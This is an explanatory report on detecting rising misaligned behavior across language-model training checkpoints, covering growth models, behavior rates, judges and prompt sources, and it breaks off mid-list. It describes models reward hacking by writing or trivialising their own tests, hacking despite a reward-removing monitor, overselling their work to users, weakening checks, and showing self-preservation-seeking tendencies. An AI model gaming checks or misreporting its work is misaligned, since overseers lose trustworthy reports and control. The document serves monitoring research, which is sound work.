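# Detecting a Rise in Misaligned Behavior Across Training Checkpoints Before It Becomes Dominant

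## What is measured, and when a behavior counts as dominant

Misaligned behavior in a language model is conduct that the model's developers did not intend and would not accept, such as cheating on a test or deceiving a user. It can start out rare and become the norm as training continues. Suppose a company trains a model to write code and rewards it whenever its program passes a set of tests. At one point in training, the model cheats in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, for instance by writing its own replacement for the testing function. Some thousands of training steps later, it cheats in most attempts. The people monitoring the training want to detect the increase while cheating is still rare. This is hard because a sample of 1,000 attempts at the early point would contain no cheating about 90% of the time.

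EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* reports a series of measurements close to this case. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, on examples of cheating in programming problems and counted how often the model cheated as training went on. The rate was 0.029% at the first measurement, based on two observed cheats, then 0.3%, 0.45%, 1.1%, 6.6%, 35%, 44% and finally 61%. Four of the types of cheat did not appear until the overall rate had reached about 1%. The rise is unsurprising, since the group trained the model directly on cheating, but the series is useful because it covers low rates, for which most studies have no data.

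### Training, checkpoints and rollouts

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and it acquires a broad base of information. The model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards some and penalizes others.

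RL alternates between producing rollouts and updating the model on them. A rollout is one complete sampled response or sequence of actions on one prompt or task. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into the Olmo 3 models, describes these two jobs as a generator and a trainer. Generation takes most of the time and energy, so an RL run leaves a very large stock of rollouts that a team can search for misbehavior without producing new ones.

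Reward hacking is earning reward through a flaw in the scoring procedure instead of by doing the intended task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small models on programming problems. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that the model could satisfy by cheating. In one version, the prompt named a testing function but did not show it, so the model could write a lenient one. A successful cheat earned the same reward as an honest solution.

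A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Developers save many, mostly to resume a run after a failure or to compare versions. Some also publish them. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released thousands of intermediate checkpoints of one model family with *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from every major stage between pretraining and RL.

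The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely a comparison can show when a behavior increased. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, before further training, after supervised fine-tuning and after RL. Qwen3-8B hacked at a rate of 0.03 after fine-tuning and 0.17 after RL. These figures show that the rise happened during the RL stage, but not whether it happened early or late in that stage.

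A checkpoint can respond to the same prompt in different ways. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The program adds the token to the text, and the process repeats until the response is complete. Two rollouts on the same prompt can therefore differ from the first token, and one may end in an honest solution while the other ends in a cheat. A model's tendency to cheat is thus a probability, and it depends on the sampling settings. The most important setting is the temperature, which controls how often the program draws unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary rollouts will usually not appear at all.

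### Three quantities that people call a rate

Researchers use "rate" to mean at least three things, and the same series of checkpoints can look quite different depending on which one they plot.

The rate on a fixed prompt x, written p(x), is the share of rollouts that show the behavior when the model answers x repeatedly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this rate the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

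The average rate over a set of N prompts is the sum of their individual rates divided by N:

(p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(x_N)) / N

A team estimates this average by running every prompt equally often and dividing the number of cheats by the number of rollouts. "Behavior rate" without a qualifier means this average for a stated set of prompts and sampling settings.

The share of prompts above a threshold is the fraction of prompts on which the model misbehaves more often than some chosen rate, say 10%. Jones and colleagues call this the behavior frequency, which is easy to confuse with the average rate across prompts.

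Two hypothetical models each attempt 1,000 programming problems. Model A has a 0.1% chance of cheating on each problem. Model B never cheats on 998 of the problems and cheats half the time on the other two.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest rate on any one prompt | 0.1% | 50% |
| Share of prompts with a rate above 10% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Chance of at least one cheat in a single pass through all prompts | 63% | 75% |

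The two models have the same average cheating rate but need different tests. Suppose a team saves effort by drawing 100 of the 1,000 problems at random and running each 100 times. For Model A, it can expect about ten cheats in 10,000 rollouts and will almost certainly see some. For Model B, the sample misses both bad problems 81% of the time, and the team sees no cheating. If the sample includes one of them, the team counts about 50 cheats and estimates an average of 0.5%, five times the true rate. A team that drew new problems at every checkpoint could see Model B's measured rate jump and then fall back to zero even though the model hadn't changed.

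The last row of the table gives what Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, which is the probability that one rollout on each of n prompts yields at least one case of the behavior. It equals 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(x_n)), and it approaches 1 as n grows even when every p(x) is tiny. It matters most after release. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that developers may test a model on thousands of examples, while users send it billions of queries a day. Because the aggregate risk depends on the number of prompts, it is not directly comparable between checkpoints tested on different numbers of prompts. Their averages remain comparable if the prompts are of the same kind.

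Variation in hacking rates across prompts also matters during training. Deng and colleagues modeled RL by giving each prompt its own probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. In their model, rewarding a hack on one prompt can raise the probability of hacking on others, and they could rank prompts by how strongly they had this effect. On this account, if two problems have a hacking rate of 50%, the model being trained will hack on them early and often, be rewarded for it, and may then hack more on other problems.

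A misaligned behavior that appears at a low rate may also never become dominant. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI used about 750 programming problems and 26 types of cheat, and found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through RL at all. The group suspected that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to the next. Deng and colleagues saw hacking take over in many runs with smaller Qwen 3 models, so the model family cannot be the whole explanation. A low rate at one checkpoint is a reason to keep measuring, because only later checkpoints can show whether the rate goes on to rise.

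### Dominance and lead time

A behavior is dominant when it appears in at least half of the rollouts in which it could appear. The threshold comes from Deng and colleagues, who define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which the model hacks in at least half of the sampled rollouts. Counting only the rollouts in which the behavior could appear matters when some tasks don't allow it. If only a fifth of the tasks have a scoring flaw, a model that exploits the flaw every time will hack in just 20% of all rollouts, and a team that divides by all rollouts would never call the behavior dominant.

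The threshold of one half is a somewhat arbitrary convention. In an experiment described in the blog post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect asked a small model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16% of responses at the start and in 47.7% after 100 training steps. By this definition the behavior was not yet dominant, though it was common. For a grave behavior, such as sabotage of the developer's own safety tests, a rate of 1% would already be far too high. The threshold provides a fixed end point from which to count backwards, and does not indicate how much misbehavior a developer should tolerate.

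Lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the point at which the behavior becomes dominant. If an alarm sounds at step 3,000 and the behavior becomes dominant at step 5,000, the lead time is 2,000 steps. If training advances 400 steps while the team samples rollouts, judges them and meets about the result, 1,600 steps remain in which to act. Lead time is zero if the alarm sounds just as the behavior becomes dominant, and negative if it sounds later.

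Few studies report lead times. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor on 24 training runs that developed emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can appear after training on a narrow task or on narrow bad data. In four runs the monitor raised the alarm before the misbehavior crossed a danger threshold, in 16 at the same checkpoint, and in four afterwards. The mean lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. The study's end point was a danger threshold rather than half of rollouts, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they show that a monitor can classify checkpoints well and still give almost no warning.

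Checkpoint spacing also limits how early a rise can be detected. In Prime Intellect's experiments on a different planted word, usage went from near zero to about half of responses in roughly 20 steps. A team that saved a checkpoint every 50 steps could have found the word almost absent in one checkpoint and dominant in the next, and no statistical method could then have detected the rise before the word became dominant.

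Nobody can know the lead time when the alarm is raised, because the behavior has not yet become dominant and the point at which it does varies from run to run. Deng and colleagues repeated each of eight training set-ups ten times with different random seeds. When they used five of the runs to predict the median onset of the other five, the prediction was off by 24% on average. A developer who trains a large model only once has no repeated runs to base a prediction on.

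### What a test of the last checkpoint leaves out

Developers often concentrate their testing on the finished model. Such tests will find a behavior that grows and persists, but late. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, a standard way of producing emergent misalignment, and saved a checkpoint every five steps over a run of 40. The last checkpoints without a statistically significant loss of alignment typically lay between steps 8 and 24. By then the models had learned, on average, 93% of the task. In five of the seven combinations of model and random seed that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment entirely while keeping at least 90% of task performance. Testing only step 40 would have revealed the misalignment, but not that a nearly equivalent model without it had existed a few checkpoints earlier.

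Other behaviors do not rise steadily. Wu and Tang, in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), followed models that could rewrite the tests for their own code. In the first ten or so steps, the models made many clumsy attempts to do this, most of which failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they switched to honest solutions. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with trivial versions that always passed, and successful hacking dominated the rest of training. A team that checked only step 20 would have concluded that the problem had gone away. The curve also depends on what the team counts. Attempted hacks started high, fell, and rose again, while successful hacks stayed low until the final rise.

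When misaligned behavior rises and then declines during training, the last checkpoint looks better than the run as a whole. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured broad misalignment at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of one pass through the training data. The rate declined towards the end in two groups of comparison models.

Such a decline could mean that further training removed the tendency, in which case the earlier peak is no longer a concern. It could also mean that the model now shows the behavior only in situations the test does not include, perhaps because training penalized it wherever it was visible. The final rate can be the same in both cases. By testing earlier checkpoints, a team can at least learn that the behavior occurred and on which prompts, which is one argument for letting outside assessors examine a whole training run.

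### The order of the work

A team that wants to catch a rise early first works out how the behavior would grow under the planned training, since that determines how closely to space the checkpoints. It then defines the behavior, assembles the prompts, and sets up a judge, usually another language model with a written rubric, to decide whether each rollout shows the behavior. Next it works out how many rollouts it needs from each checkpoint. Where plain counting would find no cases, it estimates the rate indirectly, for example by importance sampling, which draws rollouts from a model in which the behavior is common and reweights them. It also forecasts how bad the behavior will be on the worst of the many prompts it cannot test. The team also reads the model's reasoning traces (the text a reasoning model writes before its answer), looks for signals in its activations (the numbers that pass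 through the network as it works), and compares checkpoints with one another. It combines these results into a series, with a rule fixed in advance for when to raise the alarm. If the alarm sounds, the team decides whether to pause, return to an earlier checkpoint or repair the training, and then checks on new prompts whether the behavior has gone.

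## How a rare behavior grows during training

A rare behavior can grow steadily, or it can stay near zero for most of a training run and then rise sharply. Common training methods can produce either pattern, depending largely on whether the model has to produce the behavior itself before training can reinforce it.

### Logistic growth

In the simplest case, a language model can respond to a prompt in only two ways, honestly or by cheating. It cheats with probability p, and a cheat earns on average Δ more reward than an honest attempt. The size of Δ depends on how often honest attempts fail. Suppose a passing program earns 3 points and a failing one earns 0. If cheats always pass and honest attempts pass 20% of the time, Δ is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If honest attempts also always pass, Δ is zero.

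The growth is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A rate of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, a rate of 1% to about −4.6, and a rate of 0.01% to about −9.2. Suppose that every training step adds the same amount r to the log-odds. A small change in log-odds changes p by p(1−p) times as much, so

dp/dt = r p(1 − p)

where t counts training steps. This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for the spread of an advantageous gene. While p is small, the rate grows by nearly the same percentage at each step. Growth slows as p approaches 1, because few honest responses remain to be replaced.

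As the rate of cheating rises from 0.01% to 50%, its odds double about 13 times, from 1:9,999 to 1:1. The rate reaches 1% after about half of those doublings.

The log-odds rise at a constant speed if each update multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The natural policy gradient, an RL method, does this in the two-response case, with r = ηΔ, where η is the learning rate. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of cheating has a similar effect. If training can adjust only the log-odds, they rise at a speed of η(1−p), which is nearly constant while cheating is rare. The developer supplies the examples, so the rise isn't slowed by how rarely the model cheats on its own. EleutherAI's series of cheating rates came from this kind of fine-tuning.

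### Growth from the model's own samples

In most RL, the model has to produce a cheat before the trainer can reward it. The simplest method is the plain policy gradient, which adjusts the weights in the direction that most increases average reward. Suppose again that training can adjust only one number, the log-odds, now written θ. The average reward is a constant plus pΔ, and its slope with respect to θ is Δp(1−p). The trainer moves θ along that slope:

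dθ/dt = ηΔ p(1 − p)

A change in θ changes p by a further factor of p(1−p), which gives

dp/dt = ηΔ p²(1 − p)²

The squared terms make growth slow while cheating is rare, because the trainer has few examples to reinforce. At a rate of 0.01%, only one rollout in 10,000 contains a cheat. At 0.1%, the trainer has ten times as many examples, and the log-odds rise ten times as fast.

Integrating the equation gives the time from a starting rate p₀ to 50%:

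T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1−p₀) + 2 ln((1−p₀)/p₀)] / (ηΔ)

When p₀ is small, the term 1/p₀ is much larger than the others, so a behavior that starts at half the rate takes almost twice as long to become dominant. The table compares the two kinds of growth when both take 1,000 steps to go from 0.01% to 50%.

| Behavior rate | Step reached, logistic growth | Step reached, plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
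| 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 899 |
| 1% | 501 | 989 |
| 10% | 761 | 999 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under the plain policy gradient, about nine-tenths of the steps needed to reach a rate of 50% have passed by the time the rate reaches 0.1%. A team that saved a checkpoint every 50 steps would measure 0.2% at step 950 and 50% at step 1,000. The team might conclude that something new had happened in between, although the same equation governed every step.

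Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, scores each one relative to the others, and divides the scores by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group of 16 responses contains one successful cheat and 15 failed honest attempts, the cheat receives a score of √15, or about 3.9, whether its reward was 3 points higher than the others or 0.03. As long as cheats are too rare to appear twice in a group, the log-odds of cheating still rise at a rate proportional to p. Cheating therefore still stays rare for a long time and then quickly becomes common, but a tiny reward advantage can drive this growth as strongly as a large one.

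### Chance and the first example

The equations describe smooth growth, but each RL step uses a limited number of rollouts. With 256 rollouts per step and a cheating rate of 0.01%, the first cheat takes about 39 steps to appear on average. The probability of seeing none in n steps is 0.9999^(256n). If the rate stays constant until the first cheat, about a tenth of runs will produce one within four steps, and another tenth will take more than 90. The trainer can therefore start reinforcing cheating dozens of steps later in one run than in another that differs only in its random seed.

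Whether a much rarer behavior starts to grow at all depends on chance. At a rate of one in ten million, the first example takes about 39,000 steps to appear on average, and a run of 2,000 steps has a 5% chance of producing even one example.

Because of this randomness, averaging repeated runs can hide sudden jumps. If five runs each jump from near zero to 80% at different steps, their average climbs in a series of smaller increases and can look gradual. Plotting each seed separately avoids this.

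### Where shared weights change the picture

Both equations assume that all prompts are alike, that Δ and the learning rate stay fixed, and that a single adjustable number controls the behavior. A real network has millions or billions of weights and uses them for every prompt and behavior, so an update that makes cheating more likely on one problem will usually change the probability of cheating on others.

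Suppose the cheating rate is 1% on a few prompts and 0.01% on the rest. If each prompt had its own weights, policy-gradient growth would bring the rate to 50% about 93 times sooner on the few prompts than on the rest. With shared weights, learning to cheat on the few prompts also raises the rate on the others, an effect that Deng and colleagues include in their account of reward hacking. The time cheating takes to spread across the whole set then depends mainly on the prompts with the highest starting rates, and the average starting rate can be a poor predictor of that time.

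Shared weights can also slow growth if honest work on other tasks makes cheating less likely. Δ can change during training too. A model that learns to solve more problems honestly has less to gain from cheating on them, so a rising rate of cheating may level off or fall.

The equations are therefore more useful for showing which curve shapes are possible than for predicting when a behavior will spread. They imply that any behavior with a positive Δ will eventually reach 100%, but many of the measured curves level off far below that.

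### Reward hacking in Qwen3-4B

Openly released training runs with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, fairly closely match the assumptions of policy-gradient growth. Researchers trained the model with GRPO on 992 medium- and high-difficulty programming problems. The loophole, much like the one in *SimHack*, was that the model could write its own testing function. Each of the 200 training steps used 256 rollouts, 16 per problem.

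Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of rollouts. In every unprotected run with this loophole, hacking became common within about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, the finished models hacked about 79% of the time. In another 14% of rollouts, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the testing function.

At the starting rate of 0.09%, one rollout with a hack or an attempt should appear every four or five steps. Unless successful hacks were much rarer than attempts, most of the delay therefore came from the growth itself, not from waiting for the first example. If hacking reached 50% at step 90, it would have been at about 4% by step 50 under logistic growth and about 0.2% under plain policy-gradient growth. A few thousand rollouts from step 50 would be enough to distinguish the two.

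The researchers recorded outcomes at every step, so the rise did not come from wide gaps between measurements. It was abrupt relative to checkpoints spaced 50 or 100 steps apart, as was the spread of the planted word in Prime Intellect's experiments. The reported onset of 80 to 100 steps depends on the threshold the researchers chose: they counted a run as hacked once hacks outnumbered correct solutions in a step. Because the model initially solved only about 20% of the training problems, a run could meet that threshold well before hacking became dominant.

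Some variations on the experiment show that rewarding one behavior can make another more common, because both depend on the same weights. In one, the researchers removed every confirmed hack from the updates, so that no hack could earn a reward. The models still learned to replace the testing function while solving problems correctly, and they ended up hacking in 0.9% of test rollouts, compared with about zero for models trained without the loophole. Rewarding this related habit was apparently enough to raise the rate of hacking.

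In another variation, a monitor that was right 90% of the time removed the reward from any rollout it flagged. One of three runs still developed widespread hacking. The researchers calculated that a hack in that run earned 0.8 points on average, because the monitor missed one in ten, while an ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5, so Δ was smaller but still positive. The hacking rate averaged 15% across the three runs, but probably none of them had a rate near that, since most runs in the project either stayed near zero or rose to between 40% and 60%.

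When the prompt described the testing function in more detail, hacking reached only about 21% by the end of training. This was a single run, so the low figure may be due to chance, but it shows that a growing behavior does not always become dominant before a run ends.

### Growth during preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the response marked as better relative to the other. Like supervised fine-tuning, it uses examples prepared in advance, so a behavior can grow from the first step even if the model almost never produces it.

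In the simplified case with one adjustable number, the log-odds rise at a speed that doesn't depend on p. If every pair favors the behavior, the speed starts at ηβ/2, where β is a setting that controls how closely DPO keeps the model to its starting point. It then declines as the model moves away from that point. If a share f of the pairs favors the behavior and the rest oppose it, the log-odds stop rising once they have gained

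ln(f/(1 − f)) / β

If 60% of preference pairs favor the behavior and β is 0.1, the behavior's log-odds would rise by about 4, taking its rate from 0.1% to about 5% but no higher. Under DPO, the rate should therefore climb gradually and often level off before the behavior becomes dominant.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that preference training had taught the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model to comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Across 100 responses to each of 120 such prompts, the harmful response rate rose from near zero before DPO to 7.6% afterwards. Preference pairs that marked compliance as the better response caused much of the increase. When the researchers removed the 30,000 pairs that their method ranked as most responsible and trained again, the rate fell to 2.9%. The data also contained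 pairs that worked against this behavior, as in the calculation above.

Xiao and Aranguri also tested intermediate DPO checkpoints on ten of these prompts and found that the behavior emerged gradually. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the AI company Goodfire's account of the research, describes harmful compliance as rising "sharply" from one stage to the next. The two descriptions are compatible because Goodfire was comparing only the start and end of DPO, and two measurements can't show whether a large increase was gradual or sudden.

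Most of the published evidence for Olmo 3 compares measurements from just before and just after a training stage. Xiao and Aranguri measured a harmful response rate of 39.3% before DPO and 70.0% after it on harmful requests framed as role-play, using 50 responses per prompt at each checkpoint. Ai2, the institute that develops the Olmo models, also reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, and attributes part of the change to particular preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through RL.

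*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the preferences in a set of harmlessness data, so that DPO rewarded harmful answers, and trained for six different numbers of steps. Harmful compliance rose with the length of training and leveled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The rank correlation between steps and compliance was 0.986, where 1 would mean that longer training always produced more compliance. But a rank correlation measures only order, so a curve with one large jump could score just as high. The plateau is more informative about the curve's shape, and it fits the expectation that DPO slows down as it proceeds.

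Growth during one stage can also reverse in the next. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 during its later training for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things such as power or self-preservation because they help with almost any goal. The model showed this tendency on 25.0% of test items before DPO and 38.2% after it. During RL, the share peaked at 46.1% at step 200, then fell to 22.4% at step 800 and 11.8% in the released model.

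The early part of that rise is uncertain. The percentages match a test of 76 items. During DPO, 18 of them began to draw such a response and 8 stopped. If items were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The later fall from 46.1% to 11.8% is too large to dismiss as chance.

### The onset of emergent misalignment

Neither growth equation applies directly to emergent misalignment. A developer who fine-tunes a model on insecure code doesn't show it examples of threatening people or reward it for making threats. The broader misbehavior has to come from changes to weights that the model also uses outside coding, and developers can only find out when it appears by measuring it.

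*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. At each checkpoint, each model completed each of 240 sentences three times, and a judge scored each completion for alignment from 0 to 10. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, the gap between the two versions stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then widened sharply. Qwen3-235B first showed a significant gap after step 24 with one random seed and after step 12 with another. Most of the smaller models never developed a significant gap.

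The onset also depended on what the researchers measured. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a version without instruction training, answers to a standard truthfulness test were already getting worse after step 3, while broader misalignment became significant only after step 36. The training data mattered too. Models trained on reckless medical advice showed misalignment when they had learned about 39% of the task on average, compared with 93% for models trained on insecure code. Stopping early was therefore a much less useful remedy in the medical runs.

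In *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop study at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data with different amounts of bad content. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, for 210 to 281 checkpoints per run. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination, meaning made-up claims, and for malice. In the medical runs, hallucination scores jumped from step 2. Malicious answers first appeared at steps 14 to 16, and by step 20 the average malice score was 31 with mildly bad data and 47 with strongly bad data.

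The researchers report that hallucination preceded malice in medicine by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps at two steps per checkpoint. This conflicts with their other figures, which show that malice had already begun by the eighth checkpoint. The order of the two traits seems better supported than the length of the gap. In mathematics, hallucination scores rose above 60 while malice stayed near zero, although the presentation also gives an onset for malice at steps 160 to 186. A rise in hallucination is therefore not a reliable sign that malice will follow. If the order holds in medicine, a team could treat rising hallucination as an early warning of malice there, but it would need to know which kind of data it was dealing with.

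The rise in malice looks gradual or sudden depending on the time scale. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* describes misalignment as evolving gradually, and a checkpoint every two steps provides a few intermediate measurements between onset and step 20. On a chart of the whole run, the rise over those steps is an almost vertical line. The scores are averages rather than behavior rates, so an average of 47 could mean that nearly half of the answers were extremely malicious or that most were moderately so.

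A rise in misalignment may look sudden partly because it is plotted against training steps. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment with training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training examples. In most of their models, misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuations. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, no schedule gave much better alignment at a similar or lower loss. Loss often drops quickly at the start of fine-tuning, so misalignment that rises smoothly as loss falls can still jump when plotted against steps. A team that sees such a jump can check whether the loss fell steeply over the same steps.

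### Phase transitions and apparent jumps

Some researchers describe the onset of emergent misalignment as a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change of state such as freezing. Park and colleagues credit Turner and colleagues (2025) with identifying transitions in training after which misalignment becomes entrenched. Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the change into phases. According to the summary in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, they found that style and persona shifted first and alignment deteriorated last, and that this deterioration made up only about 3% of the total change in behavior. A sharp change in a model's overall behavior can therefore be weak evidence about its alignment, so researchers reporting a transition should state which quantity changed abruptly.

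A scoring cutoff can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 100 and researchers count every answer below 30 as misaligned. The average score falls by one point per step, and individual scores follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 5. When the average is 40, about 2% of answers count as misaligned. Twenty steps later, when the average is 20, about 98% do. The misalignment rate rises sharply even though the average score falls steadily. The rate is still worth tracking if answers become harmful below 30, but its steep rise would not show that the model had changed abruptly.

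Significance tests act as a cutoff too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* dates onset using such a test on 720 completions. A study with ten times as many independent completions could detect a gap about a third as large, and would often date the onset earlier in the same run. The reported steps therefore mark when the test could detect misalignment, which may have started growing earlier. The sharp widening in DeepSeek-V3.1 does not depend on the test, because it appears in the scores themselves.

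A logistic rise from 0.01% to 50% stays below 1% for about the first half of that time, so it looks flat at first on an ordinary percentage axis. On a log-odds scale, the same rise is a straight line, while policy-gradient growth curves sharply upwards. Plotting the rate on this scale therefore helps to distinguish a steady trend from an accelerating one, but only if the team has enough rollouts to measure the low rates.

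A team can investigate a suspected jump by retraining from the last checkpoint before it on the same data and saving the weights every few steps. This works well for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which train on a fixed set of examples. A repeated RL run samples new rollouts, so it may develop differently. For RL, the stored rollouts from the original run are better evidence, because they cover every step between the checkpoints before and after the jump.

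## Choosing the behavior, the prompts and the judge

A difference between two checkpoints is informative only if the team counted the same behavior on the same prompts in the same way.

### A definition that can be counted

The behavior needs a definition that a reader can check against the transcript without guessing at the model's intentions. One such definition is "In its final message, the model states that a test passed, but the transcript shows no run of that test after the last change to the code, or shows that the test failed." A definition like "The model is deceptive about its work" is poor for counting because readers will disagree about whether it includes an overconfident summary, and it leaves open whether an honest mistake counts. The team must also state the denominator, which here would be the tasks that come with a test the model can run, and decide that a rollout with three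 false claims counts once.

For some behaviors, a few lines of code can replace the judge. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *RH-Detect*, a benchmark for judges of reward hacking, to label transcripts in which a model could rewrite the test for an arithmetic puzzle. They counted a transcript as a hack if the rewritten file no longer contained the line that checked which numbers the model had used. Such a rule always gives the same transcript the same label, but it would miss a model that kept the line and disabled it another way.

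Most behaviors need a longer rubric. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes two complete rubrics, which Transluce applied to about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One covers "overselling", in which an agent describes its work to the user more favorably than the evidence supports. The judge lists the agent's claims, looks for evidence on each in the transcript, and then applies exclusions, such as for claims where the agent named the specific thing it had not checked. A false claim still counts even if the agent later corrects it. The rubric also contains worked examples of sessions that do and don't qualify, and the judge marks borderline cases.

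Transluce refined each rubric by running it on 100 random sessions and reading the cases the judge rated severe. It then used a second model to generate arguments against every severe rating. This procedure removes false alarms well but finds few of the cases the judge missed.

The choice of definition can affect the measured rate more than any plausible change in the model. On a public set of coding sessions, the judge found some overselling in 34.7% of sessions and severe overselling, meaning serious consequences or blatant misconduct, in 1.8%. A team can have the judge record both in a single pass. The broad count gives a less noisy trend because it includes more cases, and the narrow count shows whether severe cases are increasing.

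The mix of tasks can also distort the rate of misaligned behavior. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases in which an agent weakened a check on its own work, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agent could break. If the share of tasks with such rules differed between two checkpoints, the rate would change even if the model behaved the same way.

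### What has to stay fixed

The definition of the behavior, the judge, the sampling temperature and the tool environment should be the same at every checkpoint. The tool environment matters because a model often misbehaves when something goes wrong. If a web search that worked at earlier checkpoints starts to time out, the model has new opportunities to invent results.

Fixing the judge means using the same version, prompt, threshold and transcript format for every checkpoint. Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from transcripts and measured how often each of three judges scored a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen clean transcript. Removing the reasoning raised this figure from 78% to 85% for one small judge, lowered it from 98% to 95% for a stronger one, and did not change it for the third.

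If the team changes the definition or the judge partway through, it has to rescore the stored rollouts from all earlier checkpoints. If it changes the temperature or the tools, it has to sample new rollouts from those checkpoints, so it needs to have kept the weights. Without these steps, the series will contain a jump that training didn't cause. When OpenAI compared several releases of GPT-5, it had changed its graders since publishing the first model's results, so it recomputed those results to make them comparable with the later ones.

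A judge that another company hosts can become unavailable. This happened to one of the six judges in *RH-Detect* before Quan and colleagues had finished testing it, so it is missing from several comparisons. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this risk. A team that has to replace a hosted judge can compare the old and new judges on the same stored rollouts while the old one is still available.

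### Three sources of prompts

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Training rollouts | Behavior on the training tasks at every step, with no extra sampling | Behavior on other tasks |
| Stress tests built to provoke the behavior | Whether a model will do something that is very rare in ordinary use | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Prefixes of real conversations | An approximate rate in ordinary use, including for problems nobody had designed a test for | Very rare failures, or failures in uses that don't exist yet |

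Training rollouts are the easiest source to use, but the mix of tasks often changes during a run. A team can correct for this by running every checkpoint on a fixed sample of training tasks, but it will still learn little about behavior in other situations. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of the RL training behind the reasoning model o3. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training tasks, but in many stress tests over the same period, the rate of misaligned actions was high and either stayed high or rose.

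Stress tests produce many cases of misbehavior from few rollouts. GPT-5 produced harassing content in 24.1% of responses to prompts that had previously made OpenAI's models misbehave, compared with 32 per 100,000 responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. At those rates, a team would see about 24 cases in 100 stress-test responses but would need about 75,000 ordinary responses to see as many.

A stress-test score can rise while the rate in ordinary use falls. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the stress-test score for helping with violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in ordinary use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. So a team that tracks checkpoints only with stress tests can't assume that a rising score means a rising rate in ordinary use.

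### Deployment Simulation

The best-documented use of real conversations is Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. This is the prefix.
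2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a judge prompt for each category and use the rate among the simulated responses as a forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same judges on real traffic and compare.

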